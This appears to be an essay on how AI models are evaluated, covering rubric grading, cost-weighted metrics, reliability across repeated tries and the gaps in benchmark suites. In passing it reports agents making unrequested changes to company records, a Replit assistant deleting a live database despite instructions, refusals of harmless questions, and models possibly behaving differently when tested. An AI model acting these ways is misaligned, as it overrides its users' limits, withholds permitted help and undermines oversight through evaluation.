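Grading against a rubric is simpler than giving the whole answer a mark out of ten. The hard decisions are made in writing the rubric, and they may not suit other places. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan. One criterion concerned the ingredients of a cough syrup. Substituting the name of a Japanese product would have penalised true statements, because its ingredients are different. A language model drafted the changes, a specialist accepted or revised them, and two other physicians reviewed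 the result. The specialists had to rewrite only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch.

The adapted version ranked 18 models in much the same order as a plain translation did, but it reversed the verdict on 17.7% of the criteria that had changed. Repeating the grading with nothing changed reversed 7.3% of verdicts, so grader noise alone doesn't explain the difference.

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, too. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases where at least two of them had judged the same answer by the same criterion. In the Japanese project, pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of their verdicts, with a κ of 0.51.

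Little of the disagreement between physicians comes from some being stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the case, and physicians disagreed most often about answers of middling quality. Missing information or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. Writing clearer and more complete cases should therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because these gaps explain about 3% of the variation.

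Disagreement between graders can also make some models' scores less certain than others'. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of the same kind, compared the verdicts of two groups of physicians. They differed greatly in 5% to 7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's original grader for HealthBench, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. This level of agreement is good enough for an average over thousands of verdicts, where individual errors partly cancel out, but it is weak support for any single verdict. Measuring agreement also can't reveal mistakes that the physicians and the model share.

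Rubrics have gaps too. An answer that invents a side effect loses no points if no criterion mentions it. Generous scoring rules can also reward guessing. When Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 at most the first 50 tokens of each journal puzzle, its list of ten diagnoses included the correct one for 42% of the puzzles but had it first for only 12%.

### Choosing a grader

| Kind of answer | Suitable grader | Main cost |
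|---|---|---|
| A number, a name or a choice | Comparison with a key | Listing the acceptable variants |
| Translations from two versions of one system | BLEU | A reference translation for each item |
| A program | Tests, plus review if people will maintain it | Writing good tests; they are cheap to rerun |
| Advice or an explanation | An expert rubric that a model applies | Experts' time for the rubric and for checking the grader |
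| Work whose quality nobody can specify in advance | Expert readers | Experts' time for every answer |

The difference between the last two rows grows with every model tested. Hisada and colleagues graded three answers from each of 18 models to every conversation. With 1,022 criteria across all the conversations, they needed about 55,000 verdicts. At 30 seconds each, a physician would need about 460 hours, and more for each new model. A model can do the grading without a physician, but someone must first check whether its verdicts can be trusted on that task.

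Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned an open model to grade answers, using physicians' scores for only 2 to 46 cases per task. Fine-tuning raised the agreement of this model, which they call PrecepTron, with physicians by 4 to 15 points. Agreement reached 92% on the journal puzzles, the same as between physicians, but only 61% on the cases with the 19-point rubric, below Gemini's 68%. Putting a few scored examples in the prompt was less reliable and sometimes made the grading worse. PrecepTron runs on a single graphics processor, so a hospital can grade answers about its own patients without sending their records to another company.

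## Why does the right metric depend on the use?

A metric is right for a use if it ranks models by how valuable their results are in that use. How much each mistake matters depends on what the answers are for, so two people can agree on how to grade every answer and still need different metrics.

### Two ways to sort patients

Suppose a clinic gets 1,000 messages from patients, 50 of them urgent, and tests two models for flagging the urgent ones.

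| Model | Urgent cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 190 | 80.9% |
| Y | 4 | 38 | 95.8% |

Y has by far the higher accuracy. To find out which model is better for the clinic, let M be the cost of missing an urgent case and F the cost of a false alarm. X's mistakes cost M + 190F and Y's cost 4M + 38F, so X is better if

M + 190F < 4M + 38F, which means M > 50.7F

X is better if a miss is worse than about 51 false alarms, and Y is better otherwise. If a nurse spends five minutes on each false alarm, 51 of them take a little over four hours. Missing a heart attack is much worse than that, so a clinic looking for heart attacks should choose X. If "urgent" only means that the patient would like an answer today, Y is better.

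Even a model that never flags anyone has an accuracy of 95.0%, well above X's, although it misses all 50 urgent cases.

X and Y could also be the same model with different settings. Many models give each message a probability of being urgent, and the clinic chooses the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. As *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a low probability can still mean a high risk if a miss would do enough harm.

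Medical statisticians have a metric for such decisions, called net benefit. Let t be the chance of urgency at which the clinic would be indifferent between having a nurse look at the message now and leaving it for later. Since the two choices are equally good at that point, a false alarm must cost t/(1−t) times as much as catching an urgent case is worth, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) derives. If a model correctly flags TP urgent cases and raises FP false alarms among n messages, then

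net benefit = TP/n − (t/(1−t)) × FP/n

For a clinic with a threshold of 1%, X has a net benefit of 0.047 and Y 0.046. At 5%, X has 0.039 and Y 0.044. The two models tie at about 1.9%, the same break-even point as before. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes the drawback that a perfect model doesn't reliably score 1. Here it would score 0.05 because only 5% of the messages are urgent. Clinics with different patients therefore can't easily compare their figures.

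### The costs built into common metrics

Anyone who uses a standard metric is implicitly choosing costs. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, make this precise. They call a metric decision-aligned if there is some weighting of the possible costs under which it ranks models exactly as their expected value would. For yes-or-no decisions, the costs come down to one number:

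c = F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, c is 0.5. In the triage example, the break-even value is about 0.019. Schneider and colleagues list the weightings behind three common metrics:

- Accuracy puts all the weight on c = 0.5.
- The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), gives every value of c the same weight.
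- Log loss, the yes-or-no version of the loss used in training language models, gives c a weight of 1/(c(1−c)). This grows without limit near 0 and 1, where one kind of mistake costs almost nothing.

A clinic may be sure that c is below 0.05 without knowing its exact costs. Accuracy puts no weight on that range, and the Brier score puts 5% of its weight there.

Some popular metrics don't correspond to any weighting. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when he forecasts a 30% chance of rain. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, he could be well calibrated by forecasting 30% every day, but nobody could use his forecasts to decide when to take an umbrella. Schneider and colleagues prove that the usual measures of calibration error are not decision-aligned for yes-or-no decisions.

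Other uses call for a shortlist. A laboratory that can test only ten of 10,000 molecules cares only about how many of its ten work, so the right metric is the share of working molecules among the model's top ten. None of the seven classification metrics that Schneider and colleagues examined is decision-aligned for this kind of choice, because they all depend on predictions for molecules the laboratory will never test.

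They suggest averaging the value of a model's decisions over a plausible range of costs. This requires only a rough idea of how the model will be used, and in their experiments this average matched the value of the resulting decisions more consistently than the conventional metrics did.

### When a model should decline to answer

Ordinary accuracy gives a model no more credit for declining to answer than for a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise its score. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores these outcomes differently. Half of its 15,000 questions have no definite answer, for example because they leave out necessary information. A correct answer earns 1 point, and so does declining an unanswerable question. Declining an answerable question loses 2 points, because the user has to get help elsewhere. A wrong answer loses L points, where L depends on how serious the mistake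 is.

To set L, Lei and colleagues showed language models four questions at a time and asked which would be the worst to get wrong and which the least bad. People checked a selection of the results. The prices are therefore debatable, but they make the trade-off explicit. If a model has a probability p of answering an answerable question correctly, it should answer when

p ≥ (L − 2) / (L + 1)

If a mistake loses 5 points, the model should answer when it is at least 50% sure, but if a mistake loses 50 points, it should be at least 94% sure.

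The table shows four of the 20 models, all with reasoning switched off. The utility score runs from 0 for the worst possible results to 1 for the best.

| Model | Answerable questions: correct | Unanswerable questions: declined | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61.0% | 88.0% | 0.757 |

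GPT-5.6 Sol got more answerable questions right than any other model, but Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest utility score. A simple average of the two percentages would also put Gemini 3.6 Flash ahead, so its lead doesn't depend on the exact weights in the utility score. It depends more on the share of unanswerable questions, which was half in this test and is probably much lower for most users. GPT-5.6 Sol could well be the better choice when nearly every question has an answer and mistakes do little harm.

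Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 Plus better illustrate what accuracy leaves out, because they got about the same share of answerable questions right. The published rates imply that Qwen3.5 Plus gave wrong answers to about 22% of these questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to about 13%, because Gemini 3.5 Flash declined more often when it didn't have the right answer.

Lei and colleagues tried switching on reasoning in four models. This raised accuracy on answerable questions for all four, but it also made them answer more of the unanswerable ones. The utility score rose from 0.70 to 0.73 for GPT-5.6 Luna but fell from 0.75 to 0.69 for MiMo V2.5, even though MiMo's accuracy on answerable questions rose by 13 points.

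### One success in five, or five out of five

A user who runs a model several times may care about its best try or its worst. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task 80% of the time and that the tries are independent. Over five tries,

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%

chance of five successes = 0.8⁵ = 33%

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the first figure for uses such as writing code or coming up with ideas, where someone can choose the best of several outputs. It recommends the second for agents that work without supervision. The first figure is only useful to people who can recognise a success, as a programmer can by running tests on five programs. A patient who gets five different diagnoses has no easy way to tell which is right.

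Developers can also compare the chance of at least one success with the single-try score. If the first is much higher, the model can already find solutions that it doesn't produce consistently, and further training might make them more common. However, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the chance of at least one success doesn't predict how well the model will do after training.

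The choice between these figures can determine which of two models looks better. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and had each agent try every task 20 times.

| Model | Average success on one try | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
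| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 score nearly the same on a single try. But Kimi-K3 solved almost every task at least once and few of them every time, while GPT-6 Astra tended to solve a task either always or never. The single-try averages can't reveal this difference. If GPT-6 Astra had a 58.3% chance of solving every task, its chance of solving a given task 20 times in a row would be about 1 in 50,000.

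For a company that wants to automate refunds, GPT-6 Astra's pattern is more useful, because the company can find out which tasks the model handles reliably and leave the others to its staff. Running Kimi-K3 until it succeeds wouldn't work, because failed attempts have consequences. Across twelve models, 81% of the failed attempts ended normally after the agent had changed the company's records, so they could easily have passed for successes. In 43% of the failures, the agent made a change that the task didn't call for.

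The same gap appears on *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of software work, where many models' scores fall by a factor of two to three when a model must succeed on all three tries instead of at least one.

### How bad are the failures?

A count of successes also leaves out the size of the errors. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition. The competitors had to write a program to estimate the effect of a treatment in each of 7,700 datasets they couldn't see in advance. The researchers had Codex write 20 such programs and measured each one's typical error in standard deviations of the outcome.

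Three programs didn't run, and eight did about as well as the middle-ranked human entries. Two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, on a scale where 0.8 counts as a large effect. The experts' entries were much closer together.

A pass mark would treat an error of 3 standard deviations, which another of the programs had, the same as one of 100 billion. An average would depend almost entirely on the two worst programs. Neither figure would show how much the errors would harm a user. Any analyst would notice an error of 100 billion standard deviations, but an error of half a standard deviation could end up in a published study. Codex 5.2 is well behind the current models, so the experiment is better evidence about metrics than about how well AI now does statistics.

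### Metrics in five fields

| Use | A metric in use | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Share of exam questions answered correctly | The severity of mistakes, and necessary advice that is missing |
| Legal research | Share of legal questions answered correctly | Invented cases, and relevant cases that the model didn't find |
| Software | Share of tasks whose tests pass | Consistency over several tries, and the cost of later repairs |
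| Translation | BLEU | Which wrong words are dangerous, and how long the translation takes |
| Weather forecasting | Brier score | The user's own costs, and how early the forecast arrives |

Medicine has the most developed alternatives. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) uses 100 cases from written consultations between doctors and specialists. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm they would do, and the main metric gives severe mistakes more weight than mild ones. Following an AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of the cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. The researchers calculated that doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases. The raters ignored financial costs, so a hospital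 that has to ration its scans would need a metric that also accounts for them.

Models can also rank differently on harmful advice than on errors of omission. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the two separately, with higher numbers for more harm. GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for harmful advice and 1.13 for omissions, while Mistral Large scored 0.61 and 0.86. GPT-5.2 may be the safer model for someone who will also see a doctor, since the doctor can fill in the gaps. It is less clear which model is safer for someone with no other source of advice.

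Lawyers face a similar trade-off. Perrett and colleagues mention a leading law firm that submitted court filings with invented cases. A lawyer can catch these by looking up every citation, which takes time but is straightforward. A relevant case that the model failed to find is much harder to notice. For a first search, finding a large share of the relevant cases therefore matters more than avoiding a few false leads, but in a finished filing a single invented case can do serious damage.

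A translation metric should depend on how the translation will be used. Someone who reads foreign news needs only the gist, while a company that translates drug leaflets can't accept a single wrong dose. A live conversation also requires speed, because even a perfect translation is of little use if it takes thirty seconds.

In weather forecasting, the Brier score is a reasonable summary for the public, but it is a poor measure of how well rare events are forecast. Suppose a fruit grower covers her trees whenever the chance of frost is above 5%. If the real chance is 8% and the forecast gives 2%, she wrongly leaves them uncovered. On average, the forecast's error worsens the Brier score by only (0.08 − 0.02)² = 0.0036.

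### Adaptation is part of the measurement

Models for images, tissue samples or medical records often need adapting before anyone can score them on a task, and the method of adaptation affects the score. Evaluators can freeze the original model and train a small new model on its features, the numbers it computes from an image or text. They can also train the original model on a few labelled examples, or fine-tune all of it on many.

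In pathology, a scan of a tissue slide is too large to process at once, so software cuts it into tiles. The foundation model computes features for each tile, and a second, smaller model combines them into a prediction about the slide, such as whether it contains cancer. In *The Importance of Downstream Networks in Digital Pathology Foundation Models*, Bredell, Fischer and colleagues (2023) tested seven foundation models on three datasets with 162 versions of the second model, 3,402 combinations in all. No version was best for every foundation model, so a comparison that uses only one version can favour some models over others.

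Across all the versions, the scores of most of the foundation models overlapped heavily, but a model trained on ordinary photographs consistently did worse on all three datasets than the models trained on tissue images. A buyer can rely on that result more than on a small lead under a single set-up.

*FEET* (Lee, Lee and Chiang, 2024) compares methods of adaptation directly. It tests three language models for medical and scientific text on predicting from patients' histories whether an antibiotic would work. The table gives the results for gentamicin. The metric is AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient for whom the drug works than to a random patient for whom it doesn't. Guessing gives 50%.

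| Model | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MedBERT | 73.1% | 67.1% |
| SciBERT | 70.4% | 54.7% |
| BioClinicalBERT | 68.4% | 64.0% |

SciBERT scores 2 points higher than BioClinicalBERT when both are frozen and 9 points lower when both are fine-tuned. The margins of error are 3 to 4 points, so the first gap could be due to chance, but the second probably isn't. Many of the study's other gaps are also within the margins of error.

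Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of all three models on all eight antibiotics, perhaps because there were only about 6,000 patient records. But when Lee and colleagues had the older model BERT classify film reviews as positive or negative, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 47.5% to 86.0%.

SciBERT's drop on gentamicin barely shows in the area under the precision-recall curve, which Lee and colleagues also report. It fell only from 96.7% to 96.0%, probably because gentamicin works for nearly all of these patients, so even a model that guesses scores high on this metric. A hospital with few labelled records and no one to fine-tune a model should judge models by their frozen scores and use a metric that shows whether a model can identify the few patients for whom the drug won't work.

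### The case for generic metrics

Developers can't choose a metric for each use because they don't know all the uses. Church and Alonso (2024), in *Emerging trends*, compare a foundation model to a general-purpose computer processor, with prompting and fine-tuning as ways of programming it. The maker of a processor doesn't know which programs people will run on it, who those people are, what they can spend, or how much each possible result is worth to them. They see this as a reason to look for a better generic metric, and they think the processor industry found one in the SPEC benchmarks.

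Before SPEC, computer makers advertised their results on small artificial programs such as Dhrystone. John Mashey, who helped create SPEC, recalls marketing staff asking engineers to add an instruction to a processor just to speed up Dhrystone. Engineers from rival companies compared notes, found that they were all testing their machines with many of the same real programs but on different inputs, and agreed on a common set. A machine's SPEC score is how many times faster it runs these programs than a VAX 11/780, a computer from 1978. By this measure, processors became 50,000 times faster in 40 years. SPEC gave buyers the single credible number they wanted without anyone having to specify how they would use the machine.

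Choosing a metric was easier for SPEC, though, because everyone prefers a processor that does the same work in less time, even if some people would pay more for the speed than others. With AI models, people disagree about which mistakes are worse. Church and Alonso acknowledge that performance means execution time for a processor but accuracy and other metrics for a model. They suggest dividing each score by the human score on the same task. This puts different tasks on a common scale, but it doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. If a nurse sorted the clinic's messages with 90% accuracy, X would score 0.90 and Y 1.06, no matter how much harm a miss caused.

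Generic metrics also take less work to apply. Accuracy requires only an answer key, while Lei and colleagues had to price 15,000 questions and Wu and colleagues needed 12,747 expert ratings. A shared metric makes results comparable and prevents developers from choosing costs that favour their own model.

A generic metric also works well when one model is better in every respect. If Y had missed only one urgent case, it would have been the better choice for every clinic, and nobody would have needed to know the costs. Church and Alonso similarly argue that a model is easy to recommend when it does best on nearly all tasks, but that when different models do best on different tasks, the best choice depends on the user. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, for example, Kimi-K3 did best in retail, GPT-5.4 in travel bookings, and Claude Opus 5 in the other three areas.

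Developers could also keep the generic test but report misses and false alarms separately, which takes no more work than calculating accuracy. Each clinic could then weight the two counts by how serious each kind of error is for its own use.

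## How much of a model's behaviour do benchmark suites leave untested?

Even a well-chosen metric can only score the behaviour that a test brings out. A complete description of a model would give the probability of every possible output, for every input, in every context and under every setting:

P(output | input, context, settings)

The context includes earlier messages in the conversation, instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, and anything a tool has returned. The settings include the temperature and how long the model may reason.

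Nobody could measure all of a model's behaviour. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Almost all are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁷⁰ made sense, 10³⁰ would remain, while even a large suite has fewer than a million questions. Evaluators also tend to ask each question once, in one context and under one setting, so they see a single sample from the distribution of possible answers.

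Pollsters can learn a lot about millions of voters from a sample of 1,000, provided they choose it at random. But people who build benchmarks don't choose tasks at random from everything that users ask of models, because they have no list of those requests to draw from.

### Which tasks get into benchmarks

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with a US government database of occupations. A language model matched the tasks to fields of work, and human annotators agreed with its choices about 90% of the time. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Other fields where most work is digital hardly appeared.

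| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

A benchmark with more tasks doesn't necessarily cover more fields of work. WebShop, a test of online shopping, has 12,251 tasks and covers 8.7% of the fields, while GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, has 220 tasks and covers 47.8%.

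Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to benchmark builders' preference for tasks that are easy to specify and check. Employment is an imperfect yardstick, since programmers may use agents far more than managers do, and better programming can speed up other kinds of work. But a law firm that judges models by their average score on these benchmarks is judging them mostly on programming.

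Benchmarks for a single field can be just as lopsided. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, using votes by four language models to classify a sample of the questions. By that measure, more than 95% of the questions in four of the benchmarks tested knowledge, while more than 95% of those in a fifth, AthenaBench, tested analysis. A company would learn little about a model's ability to investigate break-ins by testing its recall of definitions.

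### HELM's map of 2022

Stanford's HELM, presented in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), is the main attempt to map the full range of what could be tested. Liang and colleagues first listed what they would ideally test and then recorded which parts they covered, whereas other suites started from whatever datasets were available.

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models describes each use of a model as a "scenario", which combines a task, a domain (the kind of text, who wrote it and when) and a language. One scenario might be answering questions about present-day clinical notes written by doctors in English. The paper selects 16 core scenarios and aims to measure seven things in each: accuracy, calibration, robustness to changes such as typing errors, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It covers 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and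 measure, or 87.5%. Another 26 scenarios test particular skills and risks.

Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of its core scenarios, and some well-known models had no test in common. Liang and colleagues raised the average to 96.0% by running 30 models, which took about $38,000 in fees and 19,500 hours of GPU time. HELM's extra metrics also revealed problems that accuracy scores alone had not shown. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, scored 72.6% on questions about stories, but only 38.9% when scored on its worst result across several altered versions of each question.

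But the 87.5% is a share of the grid that Liang and colleagues chose, and the space of possible uses is far larger. They say that nobody can cover every scenario. They tried to include a good range of tasks and domains, but not every combination of the two. For example, ten tasks, ten domains and ten languages make 1,000 combinations, so ten scenarios could include every task, domain and language once and still leave 990 combinations untested.

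"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) also lists what its benchmark left out. HELM had no languages other than English, no open-ended dialogue, and no clinical, financial, educational or customer-service text. It didn't cover new uses such as writing advertisements, even though companies were already selling tools for this.

Later projects filled some of the gaps. Stanford CRFM's project page for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists versions for images, audio, medicine and reasoning about tables, and the centre's *HELM Arabic* (2025) added a leaderboard for Arabic. But according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the software since 1 June 2026, and the leaderboards will get no new evaluations. Anyone who wants HELM results for a model released since then has to run the evaluation themselves.

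### Ceiling and floor

Benchmark suites commonly don't test whether a model gives a right answer every time. Kelly and colleagues used the 544 easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam* to measure a model's ceiling (what it gets right at least once in several tries) and its floor (what it gets right every time). Scoring by the floor lowered the five best models' scores from 96–98% to about 86%.

The floor is much lower because small error rates compound. Each model answered every question six times. If it was right c times, the estimated chance of four successes in four tries is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4). Kelly and colleagues multiply these estimates across the four close variants in a family. Suppose a model gets three variants right on all six tries and the fourth on five of six. Its single-try score is 23/24, or 95.8%. Its ceiling is 100%, but its floor for that family is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%.

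| Model | One try | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have been right on all 16 tries 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the lost points came from questions a model never got right in six tries, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

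Rewording made a surprising difference. A model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely to fail the others. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the models made few errors on the other three. A developer who tested only one of those three would probably have missed the problem.

These figures probably understate how well the models do in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of slightly older models had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images, such as miscounting objects. On families without images, the nine best models had floors of 83% to 97%, so people who send only text are less likely to run into these failures.

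The experiment shows that models are inconsistent on easy questions, but it does not show that people are more consistent. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the best models' single-try scores, and they did not repeat the questions or answer the variants.

### Tools, conversations and languages

An agent that uses tools has more ways to fail. A tool may time out, or a database may return its columns in a different order. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that standard benchmarks don't report how sensitive agents are to such changes. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks under normal conditions, then introduced faults, changed the format of the data and reworded the instructions. Their robustness score is the accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. An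 agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

Consistency can be measured separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, one measure of its consistency is (2p − 1)². This is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 for one that succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, while accuracy rose much faster.

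Long conversations are harder to test than single questions, because what a user writes in the tenth message depends on the model's first nine replies. A fixed list of user messages soon stops making sense, so the evaluator needs a person or another model to play the user. Liang and colleagues left dialogue out of their benchmark and to a separate project, and *Humanity's Last Exam* consists entirely of single questions. Neither benchmark can show whether a model stops following an instruction after an hour, or agrees when a user keeps insisting on something false.

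Most of the world's 6,000-plus languages have little or no test material. Liang and colleagues cite Fula, a West African language with over 65 million speakers but few if any datasets for language technology. Even within English, an average score can hide a large gap between dialects. Meta's OPT, the best of the HELM models at predicting a collection of tweets, needed 1.506 bits per byte for White English and 2.114 for African American English, about 40% more. Newer models may do better, but a suite that contains only standard English can't show whether they do.

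### What a model tends to do

Most benchmarks score whether a model's answers are correct, so they measure what it can do. Users also care about what it tends to do when they haven't specified the behaviour they want. For example, a model may be able to ask for missing information but usually guess instead.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its tries, although the questions were harmless. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered the model's floor from 67.4% to 63.0%. An evaluator interested only in ability might have left the refusals out, but a user would still have got no answer. In 8% of the wrong answers across all models, the model gave the solution to a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of responding to what the question actually said.

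Safety benchmarks do test tendencies, but only the ones on their list. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) ran 24 models on five benchmarks covering six kinds of risk: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. These don't include the risk that an agent deletes files without asking. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case where an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

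### Failures too rare to see

Suppose that a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, set this chance to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Tests without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
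|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate might be zero or might be near 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. This assumes that the tests are independent random draws from actual use.

Evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A developer could therefore draw test queries from the same distribution as users' queries and still miss a failure that users run into within hours.

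Jones and colleagues learn more from a small test by measuring how likely each query is to produce a bad output, even if the model's answer was fine. After a suitable transformation, the ten highest probabilities lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number. In one set of experiments, they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Such a forecast could warn a developer about future failures, but a factor of ten either way is a wide margin for a safety claim. The method also needs test queries that resemble the real ones.

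A developer whose model passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure can therefore claim that the failure rate is probably below 0.3% on requests like those in the test, but not that the model never fails. Whether 0.3% is good enough depends on the harm each failure does. Most companies could tolerate 3,000 clumsy summaries in a million, but not 3,000 deleted databases. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average score.

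Aviation shows the limits of testing. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight. The regulator also sets design requirements, such as requiring flight-critical software to run deterministically. Developers of language models have no equivalent guarantee, because the same prompt can produce different outputs.

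### When a sample is enough

An evaluation can be useful without covering everything a model does. A hospital that wants summaries of patient records doesn't need to know how well the model writes sonnets. It can draw 1,000 of its own records at random, have the model summarise them and ask doctors to check the results. If 90% of the summaries are acceptable, the 95% confidence interval is 88.1% to 91.9%, and this is about the same whether the hospital has 100,000 records or ten million. Liang and colleagues similarly advise readers of HELM to decide first which scenarios and metrics matter for their own use and to prioritise those results.

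Some evidence also suggests that results carry over to similar tasks. When Berriche and colleagues analysed ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks, a single underlying factor accounted for 95% of the variation. A model's overall performance on some of these tasks is therefore a good guide to its overall performance on the others. Its individual mistakes are much less predictable, as the question families in *Humanity's First Exam* show. The hospital can therefore use a sample to estimate how often the model fails, but not to predict which records it will fail on.

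A random sample is enough to measure typical quality in a known and stable use, but not when the use changes. For example, doctors may start to give the model longer records, or rely on it for decisions they used to make themselves. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release makes a test more realistic but can't account for later changes.

A random sample also gives imprecise estimates for small groups. If 2% of the hospital's records are in Polish, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them. Even if the model summarises all 20 correctly, its failure rate on Polish records could be as high as 14%. The hospital can fix this fairly easily by drawing extra Polish records. Rare but serious mistakes are harder to rule out. To show that fewer than one summary in 10,000 leaves out a dangerous allergy, doctors would have to check about 30,000 summaries and find no such omission.

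The developer of a foundation model can sample from the conversations people already have with its models, which is a good way to estimate how well a new model will handle similar ones. But if the new model can do something that no earlier model could, there are no past conversations of that kind to sample.

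## Do benchmark scores measure the named ability and predict results in use?

A hospital that has doctors check a random sample of its model-written summaries finds out directly how good they are. Most people have to rely on published benchmarks instead. They tend to conclude from a high score that the model has the ability the benchmark is named after, such as reasoning or common sense, and that it will do good work for them.

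In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Criterion validity is the degree to which its scores predict an outcome that matters outside the test. A test can have one without the other. If good spellers happened to make good lawyers, a spelling test would predict success in law without measuring any legal skill.

### What a benchmark's name promises

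In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argued that no benchmark, however large, can stand for a general ability, because it holds particular items that particular people collected. The title comes from a Sesame Street picture book about a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world, and they thought researchers were treating some benchmarks like that museum. Their main examples were ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a suite of language tests, because researchers took progress on these as progress in vision or language understanding generally. They accepted benchmarks for specific tasks, as long as people read the score as a result on that task.

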